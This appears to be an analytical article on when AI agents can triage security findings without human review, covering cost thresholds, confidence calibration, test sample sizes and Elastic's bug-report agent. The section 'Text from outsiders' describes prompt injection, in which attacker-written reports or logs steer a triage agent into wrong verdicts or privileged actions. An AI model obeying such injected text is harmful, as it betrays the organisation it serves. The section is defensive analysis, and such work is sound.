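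*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in vulnerability research, rates the capability of AI systems from A0 to A5, based on what researchers have shown them to do on real software. At A1 the system advises a person, at A4 it completes a task on a given target without human help, and at A5 it also chooses its own targets. Human review of the results afterwards doesn't lower the rating, so an A4 system could be running at L2 in a company that approves everything it does.

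A separate scale from C0 to C3 rates correctness. Lbath and colleagues find that agents have validated vulnerabilities at A4 with expert correctness (C2), even with models that anyone can download. This undermines the argument that agents can't do the work. But where no published expert rate exists, C2 means roughly nine correct results in ten, and the scale measures precision because nobody knows how many real flaws a system missed. Much of the evidence also concerns flaws that agents reported and others confirmed, so it reveals much less about the findings agents dismissed.

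| Scale | What a higher level means | Where approval of each action ends |
|---|---|---|
| Security Autonomy Matrix, L0–L4 | People check one kind of action later | L3 |
| Reavis, 0–5 | People approve actions, then plans, then only boundaries | Level 2 |
| Gartner, 1–4 | The agent crosses a further trust boundary | Level 4 |
| Cogent, 0–5 | Software handles more of the repair process | Level 3, for pre-approved ticket workflows |
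| Lbath and colleagues, A0–A5 | The system has done more of a task without help | Does not apply |

### The accuracy an action needs

These levels don't specify how accurate an agent must be before it can act alone. The required accuracy depends on how much an error and a review each cost. Let *p* be the chance that the agent's decision is right, *L* the loss from an error, *r* the cost of a review, and *m* the share of the agent's errors that reviewers miss.

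If the decision takes effect without review, the expected cost is the chance of an error times the loss:

(1 − p)L

If a person reviews it, the team pays for the review and still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses:

r + m(1 − p)L

Acceptance without review is cheaper when the first amount is smaller than the second. Moving the *L* terms to one side gives (1 − p)(1 − m)L < r, and therefore

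p > 1 − r/((1 − m)L)

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, call this comparison standard in research on when a classifier should leave a case to someone else. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a similar rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. That rule uses the chance that an error remains after review, and the two rules are the same if that chance is m(1 − p).

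With invented figures, the rule gives very different answers for two triage decisions:

| | Owner assignment | Dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a review (r) | $10 | $45 |
| Loss from an error (L) | $60 | $20,000 |
| Share of errors reviewers miss (m) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Accuracy needed | about 79% | about 99.7% |
| Errors the team can tolerate | about 1 in 5 | about 1 in 356 |

The $45 is the cost of half an hour of an engineer's time at $90 an hour. The $20,000 could be the expected loss from a dismissed flaw that attackers have a 0.4% chance of exploiting, if an exploit would cost $5 million.

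An agent's dismissals can be highly precise and still not be reliable enough to accept without review. In the earlier example, 50 dismissals scored above 0.9 and one of them was a real flaw, a precision of 98%. If the team accepts all 50 without review, it can expect to lose $20,000. Reviewing them costs $2,250, plus an expected loss of $4,000 because the reviewer has a 20% chance of missing the flaw too, for a total of $6,250. At 98% precision, skipping review would save money only if a wrong dismissal cost less than about $2,800.

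A single threshold for every action is therefore a mistake. Cogent gives the example of a rule that lets actions above 95% confidence proceed and sends the rest to a person. With the figures above, 95% is needlessly strict for naming an owner and much too lax for dismissing a finding, even if the confidence is accurate. In Cogent's *Autonomy, built for real environments*, customers set the thresholds, which is better if they set a separate one for each action.

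An agent also needs different thresholds for dismissing a finding and accepting one. Yu and colleagues studied a model that predicts when a river will be too warm for salmon. They assumed that missing a dangerous day is 100 times as bad as having a person review a prediction, and that a false alarm is three times as bad. If the reviewer is always right, a person should review a "safe" prediction when its chance of being wrong exceeds 1%, but a "dangerous" prediction only when that chance exceeds 33%. Similarly, wrongly dismissing a finding is worse than wrongly accepting one, because wrong acceptances usually come to light.

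Some developers build this difference into the agent's instructions. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), the prompt for a system that triages security alerts says that a false-positive verdict closes the alert, possibly for good, and that a missed attack is substantially worse than a needless escalation. Before dismissing an alert, the agent has to find a positive reason to believe the activity is harmless, or show that the alert itself contains nothing suspicious. This should reduce wrong dismissals, but the prompt alone doesn't show how many remain.

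While people still check an agent's work, the time the agent saves also depends on how much effort checking takes. *The Checking Problem*, a 2026 analysis of AI in regulated companies, argues that a tool is worth using even with full review when checking an answer takes much less effort than producing it, but not when checking takes nearly as much effort as deciding. An owner assignment is quick to check against the inventory. Checking a dismissal properly can mean tracing the data through the code again, which is most of the work the agent was supposed to save. This check is quicker if the agent points to the exact line that blocks the attack.

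### Where the formula misleads

A team can estimate the loss from a misrouted ticket fairly easily from old tickets. The expected loss from a wrong dismissal is the small chance of an attack multiplied by its large cost, and the team has to guess both. Google's researchers saw attackers use 0.23% of published vulnerabilities. If the team takes that as the chance of an attack, *L* falls to $11,500 and the team can tolerate one error in about 200. If the chance stays at 0.4% but a successful attack costs $50 million, *L* is $200,000 and the team can tolerate one error in about 3,600. Each set of assumptions is reasonable for some companies.

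A team can avoid some of the guesswork by solving the formula for the break-even loss, r/((1 − m)(1 − p)), which gave the $2,800 above. People who can't estimate the cost of a missed flaw can often still judge whether it would exceed that amount.

Expected cost is also the same for a certain loss of $20,000 and a 0.4% chance of losing $5 million. A small company may survive the first and not the second, so it would reasonably demand higher accuracy than the formula gives. The formula doesn't include an organization's risk appetite. Chris Goettl of the security company Ivanti said in IT Brew's *Your AI cybersecurity scanner just found a billion vulnerabilities. Now what?* that keeping a person in the loop depends on the organization defining that appetite.

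Errors may also share a cause. An agent that is wrong about how one web framework cleans user input may dismiss every finding that depends on it. Its record would look excellent until it triaged a project using that framework, when it would get many findings wrong in a row. Reviewers may make the same mistake. *m* depends on how often they miss the agent's actual errors, which are likely to be harder than average cases, so a miss rate measured on ordinary findings is probably too low.

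Under the formula, the worse the reviewers are, the less accurate an agent has to be to act alone. If reviewers missed 80% of the agent's errors instead of 20%, the accuracy needed for a dismissal would drop from 99.7% to 98.9%. The agent's errors would cost as much as before, and the threshold would drop only because the review had become less useful, so a team in that position should first try to improve the review. The formula also leaves out the possibility that reviewers overturn correct decisions, a complication Lonkar lists, which would favor letting the agent act alone.

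An agent with no recorded errors may still make too many to act alone. Lonkar shows that if people check *n* independent decisions and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as roughly 3/n, with 95% confidence. A team would need 13 checks without an error to show that an agent meets the 79% standard for owner assignments, but 1,064 to show that it meets the standard for dismissals. If the team checks 20 merges a week for 13 weeks and finds no errors, it has 260 clean checks and can rule out an error rate above about 1.1%. That is more than enough if the team reruns both attacks before closing the ticket, which keeps the cost of a wrong merge to $300. With a $15 review and reviewers who miss a fifth of the errors, the team could tolerate an error rate of about 6%. If nobody reruns the attacks and a wrong merge costs $5,000, the tolerable rate falls below 0.4%, and 260 clean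 checks aren't enough.

These numbers assume independent decisions, so related findings from one project provide less evidence. A team has to test separately whether an agent's confidence scores can identify the decisions that are accurate enough.

### Text from outsiders

So far, *p* has been an average that assumes nobody chose the findings to fool the agent. That assumption fails when the agent reads text from outside the company, because a language model can't reliably separate the material it is judging from the instructions it is following. In an attack called prompt injection, someone can write a report, a log entry or a comment in open-source code that steers the agent towards a particular verdict or action.

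An agent might be right about 99.9% of ordinary reports and still fail nearly every time on text written to fool it. An attacker can keep trying until something works and then reuse it. Higher accuracy on ordinary findings doesn't remove this problem, so an agent exposed to such text should have less authority, however good its record is. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which text injected into logs misled a model that was triaging alerts.

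The damage a manipulated agent can do depends on its permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance, written by six agencies, describes a "confused deputy", a trusted agent that someone with few rights manipulates into doing what they couldn't do themselves. For example, an agent that triages a bug bounty researcher's submission may be able to close other people's reports and read a company's private code, neither of which the researcher can do. If the agent can also send replies, it could pass on what it has read.

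The remedy is to hold actions that could do serious damage at L2 or below in any workflow that includes outside text, and to limit what the agent can read. Sasha Slankamenac of the technology company Dariel writes in IT-Online that an agent will probably obey a prompt telling it not to disable a privileged account, but if the rule matters, the agent shouldn't have that permission without a built-in approval step. Elastic, for example, separates its agent's analysis of reports from the actions that follow. Approval helps less if the reviewer sees only the agent's summary, since the outside text may have influenced it.

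Nearly every finding contains some outside text, even if only in a third-party library, so applying this rule without exceptions would require a person to review nearly every one. The exceptions should be decisions that the text can't easily influence. A fixed check that two findings share a file and line gives the same result whatever the report's author wrote, and an ownership lookup can use the company's inventory without consulting the report.

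### The case against approving everything

Slankamenac argues that requiring human approval at every step brings back the delay that automation was meant to remove. A company can automate a whole investigation and "still have the response sitting with one person waiting to approve it". Slankamenac would rather people set policy and approve only decisions with serious consequences. Management might accept that one or two percent of an agent's actions will be mistakes that someone has to reverse by hand. Gartner likewise warns that excessive restrictions on simple agents slow delivery and encourage staff to build agents outside official channels.

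Delay can be harmful. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 published vulnerabilities from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. For vulnerabilities that the US government listed as exploited within 90 days of publication, the median time to listing has been two to five days every year since 2022. A confirmed flaw of that kind shouldn't wait a week for someone to approve who is assigned to it.

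The argument is much weaker for dismissals. Waiting a week for someone to confirm that a false finding is false does no harm. If the finding is real, the wait delays the repair, but without the review no one would have repaired it. The tolerance of one or two percent doesn't apply to dismissals either, because it assumes that someone will notice the mistakes and reverse them. That tolerance is also about four to seven times the error rate that the invented figures allow for a dismissal.

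The formula can account for delay by adding its cost to the cost of review. If waiting for approval costs $15 per owner assignment, the accuracy an agent needs to skip review falls from 79% to 48%. For a dismissal, adding a dollar or two for delay hardly changes the required accuracy.

Reviewing dismissals does take up people who could be confirming serious flaws. Yu and colleagues show that when there isn't time to review everything that deserves it, the cheapest policy is to review the cases with the largest expected saving. With the invented figures, reviewing an owner assignment that is 70% likely to be right saves an average of $4.40 after paying for the review. Reviewing a dismissal that is 99% likely to be right saves $115, so the dismissal should come first even though the agent is far surer of it and the review takes more than four times as long.

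## Testing whether a confidence score can be relied on

A confidence threshold is useful only if enough of the decisions scoring above it are right. An agent's confidence score is a number between 0 and 1, but it may not match the probability that the decision is right. If a team accepts dismissals scored 0.99, it may find that 99% of them are right, or only 85%. The team can find out only by comparing past scores with what turned out to be true.

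### Where the scores come from

The easiest way to get a confidence score is to ask the agent to write a number next to its verdict. This works with any model, but the numbers are often coarse. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ordinary chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of cases. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, did so in 61.1%. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) found that a small open model used only eight different values across 10,705 answers. With so few values, a small change in the threshold either does nothing or lets through a large block of decisions.

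Stated numbers also tend to be too high. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in situations where it should have been uncertain. It wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time in words and 80% when it had to give a number. Newer models vary widely. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked six companies' leading models 41 questions about financial documents, three times each. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol rated all 123 of its answers at 90 or above, averaging 98.5, but got only 83% right, so a threshold of 90 would have accepted every answer. Anthropic's Fable 5 did much better. Its ratings of 90 or above averaged 94.5, and 94.8% of those answers were right. Sánchez's automatic grader rejected some correct answers because of their wording, so the gap between GPT-5.6-sol's confidence and its accuracy is probably somewhat smaller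 than it looks.

Token probabilities are another source of confidence scores. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every token it could write next. Averaging these probabilities over the verdict gives a much finer scale, but they aren't available for many commercial models. The choice of tokens to average also matters. Alves and Vermeersch measured how well each score separated right answers from wrong ones using the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A coin toss gives 0.5. The average over the answer itself reached 0.80, but the average over the model's whole output, including formatting and a longer explanation, reached only 0.64. A triage agent may also write several pages before its verdict. By then the verdict probably follows from the preceding text,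 so its tokens may get a probability near 1 even if the investigation was poor.

A team can also run the agent several times on the same finding, or have several agents judge it, and use the share that agree as the score. Ten runs cost about ten times as much as one. More importantly, agreement is weak evidence if the runs make the same mistakes. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* tested five ways of organizing an agent that triages security alerts, including a majority vote over several investigations. All five missed at least 40.4% of the alerts that came from real attacks. Using models from different companies should help, but Sánchez found that six models tended to fail on the same questions, with an average correlation between their results of 0.43, or 0.21 after a review of the grading.

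The remaining option is to train a separate model on past decisions to predict whether a new one is right. In Alves and Vermeersch's test, a simple classifier that used the language model's internal state did best, with an AUROC of about 0.88. Classifiers that used only the text of the question and answer reached 0.80, and they also work with closed models. But these classifiers need many past decisions known to be right or wrong, and triage records are a poor source because nobody rechecks most dismissals. A classifier trained on the ticket history would partly learn which dismissals drew no complaint. It may also lose its advantage on a new kind of question. About 98% of the answers in the test came from a single reading-comprehension dataset. On the 164 that didn't, the best classifier scored 0.62 and asking the language model to grade the answer scored 0.66, but the sample was too small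 to show which was better.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

A score is calibrated if it matches how often decisions with that score are right, so that about 80% of the decisions scored 0.80 are correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, a team sorts past decisions into bins by score, finds the gap between the average score and the share right in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its share of the decisions:

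ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |share right in bin b − average score in bin b|

Here *n_b* is the number of decisions in bin *b* and *n* is the total. Suppose an agent has made 200 decisions at three levels of confidence.

| Score | Decisions | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 86 | 86% | 0.09 |
| 0.80 | 60 | 48 | 80% | 0 |
| 0.60 | 40 | 26 | 65% | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.055, an average gap of 5.5 percentage points. If the team sets its threshold at 0.9, only the top group skips review, and that group is wrong 14% of the time instead of the 5% expected from its score. The ECE understates this group's 9-point gap because half of the ECE's weight comes from decisions that a person would review anyway.

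The result also depends on the bins. If the team put all 200 decisions into one bin, the average score would be 0.835 and the share right 0.80, so the ECE would fall to 0.035 without any change in the agent. This is one reason why ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, prefer the Brier score, which needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the score *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one:

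Brier score = (1/n) Σ (p − y)²

A lower Brier score is better. A right decision given a confidence of 0.95 adds only 0.0025 to the sum of squared errors, while a wrong one adds 0.9025. The Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true estimate of the probability.

The example agent's Brier score for the 200 decisions is 0.158. Giving every decision a score of 0.80 would result in a Brier score of 0.160, so the agent's scores are only slightly more useful than a constant. The constant would have an ECE of zero, because 80% of the decisions are right, but it would be useless for choosing which decisions to review.

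Alves and Vermeersch separate these two qualities with a standard decomposition of the Brier score:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error here is the average squared gap in each bin. Resolution measures how much the share of right decisions differs between low and high scores, and uncertainty depends only on that share overall. In the example, the three terms are 0.0046, 0.0063 and 0.16. A constant score has no resolution. In Alves and Vermeersch's results, the scores with the lowest ECE were mostly the worst at separating right answers from wrong ones.

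| Source of the score | ECE (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier reading the model's internal state | 0.22 | 0.064 |
| Classifiers reading only the text | 0.23–0.30 | about 0.06 |
| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.11 | 0.051 |
| The same model asked to grade the answer | 0.07 | 0.029 |
| Number stated along with the answer | 0.07 | 0.012 |
| The same score for every answer | 0.00 | 0 |

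A team choosing by expected calibration error (ECE) would pick the model's stated confidence over the classifier, even though the classifier was better at screening out wrong answers. At a threshold of 0.5, filtering by stated confidence kept nearly every answer, and 82% of those were right, barely above the model's overall accuracy of 80%. Filtering with the classifier kept 76% of the right answers, and 95% of the answers it kept were right. These figures come from one model with two billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the gaps may differ in size for a triage agent.

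### What recalibration changes

A team can easily fix a high ECE by replacing each score with the share of past decisions with that score that were right. In the example, 0.95 becomes 0.86 and 0.60 becomes 0.65. The ECE on those 200 decisions falls to zero, but the top group still contains 14 mistakes.

In *Beyond Confidence*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) tested how much recalibration helps models that analyze code. They trained seven code models to judge whether C functions from two open-source projects were vulnerable. They then measured each model's uncertainty in 13 ways, such as the highest probability it gave to any answer or the spread of its answers over repeated runs, and recalibrated these measures with three standard methods. Before recalibration, the ECE ranged from 1.8% to 48.7%. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to past results, often reduced it to between 0.4% and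 8.6%. Temperature scaling, which divides every score by the same number, was less dependable and sometimes increased the ECE.

Recalibration barely improved the choice of which predictions to accept. Rathnasuriya and Yang measured this by rejecting the least confident predictions step by step and averaging the accuracy of those that remained, which gives the area under the accuracy-rejection curve. For CodeBERT, one of the better models, recalibration cut the ECE of one signal from 12.9% to about 2.2%, but this area stayed near 0.754. CodeBERT was right 63% of the time, so rejecting predictions at random would give an area of about 0.63, while rejecting all the wrong ones first would give about 0.92. The signal therefore helped identify which predictions to accept about as well before recalibration as after.

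Most recalibration applies a strictly increasing function to the scores, which keeps the decisions in the same order. A team that accepts the most confident half of the 200 decisions therefore accepts the same 100 before and after. Recalibration can change which decisions pass a fixed threshold, though. With a threshold of 0.9, all 100 decisions in the top group pass before recalibration and none pass afterwards, because their score is now 0.86. That is a benefit, since a threshold of 0.9 suggests an error rate of at most 10%, and 14% of these decisions are wrong. But recalibration can't identify which 14 of the 100 are wrong.

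Isotonic regression, the third method in the study, fits a step function instead of a smooth curve, so it can give many different scores the same new value. If 400 findings all get 0.97, a threshold passes either all of them or none, even though the original scores might have separated some of them.

The order of the scores also determines whether automation saves any work. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) derives the smallest share of decisions that a person must review. If an agent is wrong at a rate *μ* and the team tolerates an error rate *α* among accepted decisions, that share is (μ − α)/(1 − α). The example agent is wrong 20% of the time, so a 5% target requires reviewing at least 15.8% of its decisions, or 32 of the 200. Reviewing 32 is enough only if the 32 lowest scores all belong to mistakes. In the example, even the most confident group is wrong 14%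 of the time, so no threshold meets the 5% target and a person would have to review all 200.

The seven models in Rathnasuriya and Yang's study were small, with at most seven billion parameters, and were right only about 60% to 64% of the time. About 54% of the functions in the dataset were vulnerable, so a model that always answered "vulnerable" would have done nearly as well. A current agent that reads other files and runs tests may well produce more informative scores. But the point about order follows from arithmetic, so it applies to any model.

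### What stated confidence predicts

Even stated confidence scores that are well spread may measure something other than the chance of being right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer questions and rate their confidence. The models later saw their answers and chose whether to give them to a user or say "I don't know", a choice they didn't know about when they rated their confidence.

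The ratings predicted the later choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right. Across four models and two sets of questions, numeric ratings predicted correctness with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.68, in some cases barely better than chance. Their AUROC for the later choice was typically 0.20 higher. Token probabilities predicted correctness better than the ratings did, with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.80, and predicted the later choice about as well as the ratings. Kumaran found the same pattern in the stated confidence of four reasoning models.

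The experiment used quiz and exam questions, and no one seems to have repeated it with vulnerability triage. If the result carries over, a high score on a dismissal mainly shows that the agent would stand by it. Asking the agent afterwards whether a person should look at the finding would then add little, because the answer would mostly reflect the same thing. Asking it to check its own verdicts could make them less accurate. In the study of alert triage, an agent that did this corrected 16 wrong verdicts but changed 79 correct ones to wrong ones.

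Models also seem to make poor use of the confidence they state. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models that they would gain one point for a right answer, lose *λ* points for a wrong one and score zero for declining to answer. Under these rules, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is at least λ/(1 + λ), a break-even rule like the one for skipping review. At a penalty of 100, that means being about 99% sure. Yet the models almost never declined, however high the penalty, and explicitly telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

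When Wang and colleagues applied the threshold themselves, using the models' stated confidence, all ten models scored better on a very hard exam. All ten still finished below zero, the score for never answering, so their stated confidence was evidently still too high. These were mostly 2025 models, and newer ones may respond better to penalties. For now, applying the threshold in the program that receives the agent's verdict is safer than prompting the agent to dismiss only when it is sure. The team also has to set that threshold from measured error rates, because the stated confidence is unreliable.

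### When every agent agrees

*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a month-long search for flaws in open-source software by large groups of agents, some of which were told to disprove other agents' findings. In the encryption library OpenSSL, the agents reported a padding oracle, a flaw that lets an attacker decrypt a message by sending altered copies and watching how the software responds to each. More than 80 agents endorsed the finding, including ten assigned to review it, and they rated its severity at 5.9 out of 10.

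The flaw did not exist. An agent with no knowledge of the earlier discussion compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases, and OpenSSL gave identical responses where the attack needed different ones. All the reviewers had assumed that OpenSSL would recover the real key from an altered message that happened to have valid padding, but it recovers that key only from the original message.

If ten independent reviewers each had a one-in-five chance of accepting a false claim, all ten would accept it about once in ten million times. The reviewers clearly weren't independent. They read the same code and had similar training. Agarwal also cites earlier research in which two language models agreed about 60% of the time when both were wrong. A score based on agreement would have given this finding the highest possible confidence.

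Agents can also unanimously reject a real flaw. In lcms2, a color-management library, they rejected an integer overflow because triggering it seemed to require a 174-megabyte file that an attacker couldn't plausibly deliver. An agent assigned to look for other ways to trigger the flaw then found one that needed only 4.8 kilobytes. The flaw is now listed as CVE-2026-41254. Agarwal credits a human override with rescuing the finding, since the system couldn't automatically revive a rejected one. This case is more worrying for triage, because a team that accepts unanimous dismissals without review would have closed the ticket.

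These cases show that unanimous agents can be wrong, but not how often. Agarwal worked alone, changed the method along the way and didn't measure how many real flaws the agents rejected. Agreement might still be a useful score for ordinary findings. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) recommends treating agreement as a signal and measuring how it relates to correctness, as with any other score. When a team can run the attack, as in the OpenSSL case, a single test is better evidence than more agents' opinions.

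### Running the test

The test starts with past findings whose true status the team knows. These findings should be held out, meaning that nobody used them to write the agent's instructions, adjust its settings or train a scoring model. Their status must also be established independently of the agent, such as by reproducing the attack or having an engineer investigate. For dismissed findings, this usually means reinvestigating a random sample, because the ticket history records only that somebody closed them.

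The team then divides the findings into two sets. Related findings should stay in the same set, because if ten warnings about one faulty function are split between the two, the second set partly repeats the first. Putting the most recent findings in the second set also makes sense, since the agent will be working on new ones.

Rathnasuriya and Yang recommend deciding at the start which error matters. For dismissals, it is the share of accepted "safe" verdicts where the code is in fact vulnerable. The team uses one set of findings to find the threshold that accepts the most decisions while keeping this share below its limit, then applies that threshold unchanged to a second set. If a team tries 20 thresholds on the same findings, one may look good by luck, and the second set will show whether it did. Researchers call this approach selective prediction, and *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*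 traces it to work from 1970 on the trade-off between making errors and declining to decide.

A low overall error rate can hide a category with a much higher one. Suppose the agent dismisses 1,000 findings above the threshold and gets ten wrong, an error rate of 1%. If 900 are command injection findings with one mistake and 100 are access-control findings with nine, the error rates are about 0.1% and 9%. The team can let the agent dismiss the command injection findings and send the access-control findings to a person. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example. Every answer has a score of 0.8 and 80% are right, but all the wrong ones confuse minutes with hours. The expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, yet anyone who sorted the mistakes by type could predict every one. Sensible categories for triage include the type of flaw, the programming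 language, the scanner and the product.

The team has to repeat the test after any change of model, because a better model can give worse confidence scores. ffrench-Constant and colleagues compared 15 models on 200 questions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst Brier score, 0.367, even though the comparison included the older Gemini 2.5 models. The larger Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the best, at 0.103. Settings can also matter, as with OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a Brier score of 0.141 at low reasoning effort and 0.117 at the standard level. New instructions or tools could have a similar effect, so they also justify a retest.

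A retest takes much less work than the first test, because the team already knows the correct answer for each finding and only has to run the new agent on them. But the team should keep adding recent findings, because old flaws that have since become public may be in a newer model's training data, which would make the model look better than it is.

### How many decisions to check

A team needs to check about 300 decisions (exactly 299) and find no errors to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, according to Lonkar's 3/n rule. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026), which used a triage system to look for flaws in add-ons for AI agents, rechecked 50 findings that the system had filtered out and found no missed vulnerability. With a sample that small, the true rate could still have been as high as 5.8%. A sample of 200 excluded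 add-ons contained one missed vulnerability, which gives an upper limit of 2.4%.

A team that expects an occasional error needs a larger sample.

| Errors found | Decisions needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

The team should choose a row before it starts testing. If it plans for 299 decisions, finds an error and carries on to 473, the agent gets two chances to pass, and the confidence falls below 95%.

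A test with the smallest sample is also hard to pass. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5%, well below the limit, has only a 22% chance of making 299 decisions without an error. If the true rate is 0.1%, the chance is 74%. A team that believes its agent is good but not close to perfect should therefore plan a larger sample from the start.

At half an hour each, 299 dismissals take about 150 hours to investigate. A team needs that many for each category it wants a separate guarantee for, so five categories require about 1,500 decisions. A stricter limit requires even more, such as the 1,064 clean checks needed for the hypothetical dismissal costs used earlier. Most teams will probably be able to do this only for their largest categories and will have to keep the others under review.

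These samples have to come from decisions above the threshold, because those will skip review. They measure the precision of the accepted dismissals, but not the agent's recall of real flaws. To show that the agent wrongly dismisses fewer than 1% of real flaws, the team needs about 300 findings known to be real. If a quarter of incoming findings are real, the team would have to investigate around 1,200 to collect them.

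### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control chooses a threshold with a mathematical guarantee, even if the scores are uncalibrated or poor. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) starts with a loss that never increases as the threshold rises. In triage, the loss could be 1 when the agent closes a real flaw without review and 0 otherwise. Raising the threshold sends more findings to people, so it never adds a wrong closure.

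The team counts the wrong closures at each threshold on *n* past findings, then picks the lowest threshold for which

(wrong closures + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where *α* is the rate it will tolerate. With 500 past findings and a limit of 1%, it can lower the threshold until there are four wrong closures, since 5/501 is just under 1%. With fewer than 99 findings, no threshold that lets the agent close anything can satisfy the rule, because even zero wrong closures would give more than 1%. The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next finding goes wrong.

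The guarantee is that the expected loss on the next finding is at most *α*, which here means at most a 1% chance that the finding is a real flaw and the agent closes it. The guarantee holds even if the scores are useless, but the threshold then ends up so high that nearly every finding goes to review.

This promise is weaker than it may sound. The 1% is a share of all incoming findings, so if a quarter of them are real, it equals 4% of the real flaws. If the agent closes a fifth of the findings without review, it equals 5% of those closures. The guarantee is also an average over the random choice of both the past findings and the next one, according to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024). A team with an unlucky sample could therefore end up with a threshold that lets through 2%. A clean sample of 299 supports a claim about one particular threshold, with 95% confidence,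 which is usually closer to what a team wants to know.

The original method also doesn't cover the error rate among accepted decisions, because that rate can rise with the threshold. Suppose 100 dismissals clear a threshold of 0.9 and one is wrong. The error rate is 1%. If only 20 clear a threshold of 0.97 and the wrong one is among them, the rate is 5%. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method to losses that can rise in this way. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) instead uses Clopper-Pearson limits, the exact statistics behind the sample sizes above, to bound the error rate among the verdicts a language model is allowed to give.

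Conformal risk control assumes that past and future findings are exchangeable, which roughly means that if they were shuffled together, no one could tell which came later. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) warns that real data may violate this assumption, and in vulnerability triage it often will. A new scanner, a product in another programming language or a wave of AI-written reports changes the mix of findings, and a new model changes the scores. The clean-sample test depends on much the same assumption, because its results apply only to the kind of findings in the sample. Neither method protects against reports written to fool the agent.

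## Accepting or dismissing a finding without review

Elastic and Semgrep, which sells a code scanner, have both published accuracy figures for agents that judge whether findings are real, but neither describes letting its agent close a finding. Elastic's agent recommends a verdict and a person decides. Semgrep's may hide a finding from developers but leaves it open for the security team. Their figures, and most independent tests, suggest that a person should review dismissals. Accepting a finding without review is safer than dismissing one, at least when the agent can produce a working attack.

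### How Elastic's agent reaches a recommendation

HackerOne's AI sorts Elastic's incoming bug bounty reports first, and only those it marks for validation go on to Elastic's own agent. Elastic doesn't say whether a person also checks the reports that HackerOne's AI holds back. The agent, which runs on Anthropic's Claude, works through each remaining report in eight stages:

1. It summarizes the claim, including the product, the version and the supposed impact.
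2. It judges whether the report describes a security problem or a misunderstanding of the product.
3. It works out who could realistically carry out the attack, and whether that person already has equivalent access.
4. It checks that Elastic still supports the affected product and version.
5. It calculates a CVSS severity score.
6. It decides whether a machine could reproduce the attack, and in which environment.
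7. It recommends reproducing the attack, accepting the report as theoretical, rejecting it, or asking the researcher for more information.
8. It rereads its analysis for signs that it adopted the researcher's framing, and compares its recommendation with similar past reports.

Elastic considers the question of the realistic attacker the most important, because many reports describe a product working as designed. For example, Elasticsearch can fetch data from other servers, which is a flaw only if an attacker bypasses a restriction or can trigger a request without the necessary rights. A general-purpose model wouldn't have this information, so Elastic wrote such rules into the agent's instructions. It also gave the agent the past acceptance rate for each type of flaw and told it to require more evidence for types that are rarely valid. Elastic credits these rules and rates with the largest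 gain in accuracy, but they could also make the agent too quick to reject a real flaw of a type that is rarely accepted.

A second agent then reviews the report, forming its own view and severity score before it sees the first agent's analysis. It can agree, correct details or disagree. If it disagrees, the process stops and both views go to an engineer. In Elastic's tests, this review caught errors such as inflated severity in roughly 15% of cases. Both agents run on Claude, though, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reviewers.

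If the analysis recommends reproduction, a separate virtual machine installs the product and runs the researcher's steps in a sandbox, by default without internet access. The system posts everything as an internal comment on the report, and an engineer reads it and decides whether to reply to the researcher, open a ticket or overrule the agent. The whole process costs about $2 for a typical report.

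### Agreement with Elastic's engineers

Elastic compared the agent's recommendations with its engineers' decisions on 764 past reports, and the two matched in 85% of cases. If a quarter of those reports were valid, as on HackerOne overall, an agent that rejected every report would still have matched in 75% of cases.

In a smaller test, Elastic ran the agent on a sample of 300 reports, studied its errors, added rules and repeated this for five rounds. Accuracy rose from 75% to 84%, and precision rose from 52% to 68%. Precision presumably refers to acceptances. If so, engineers had turned down about a third of the reports that the agent marked for acceptance in the last round.

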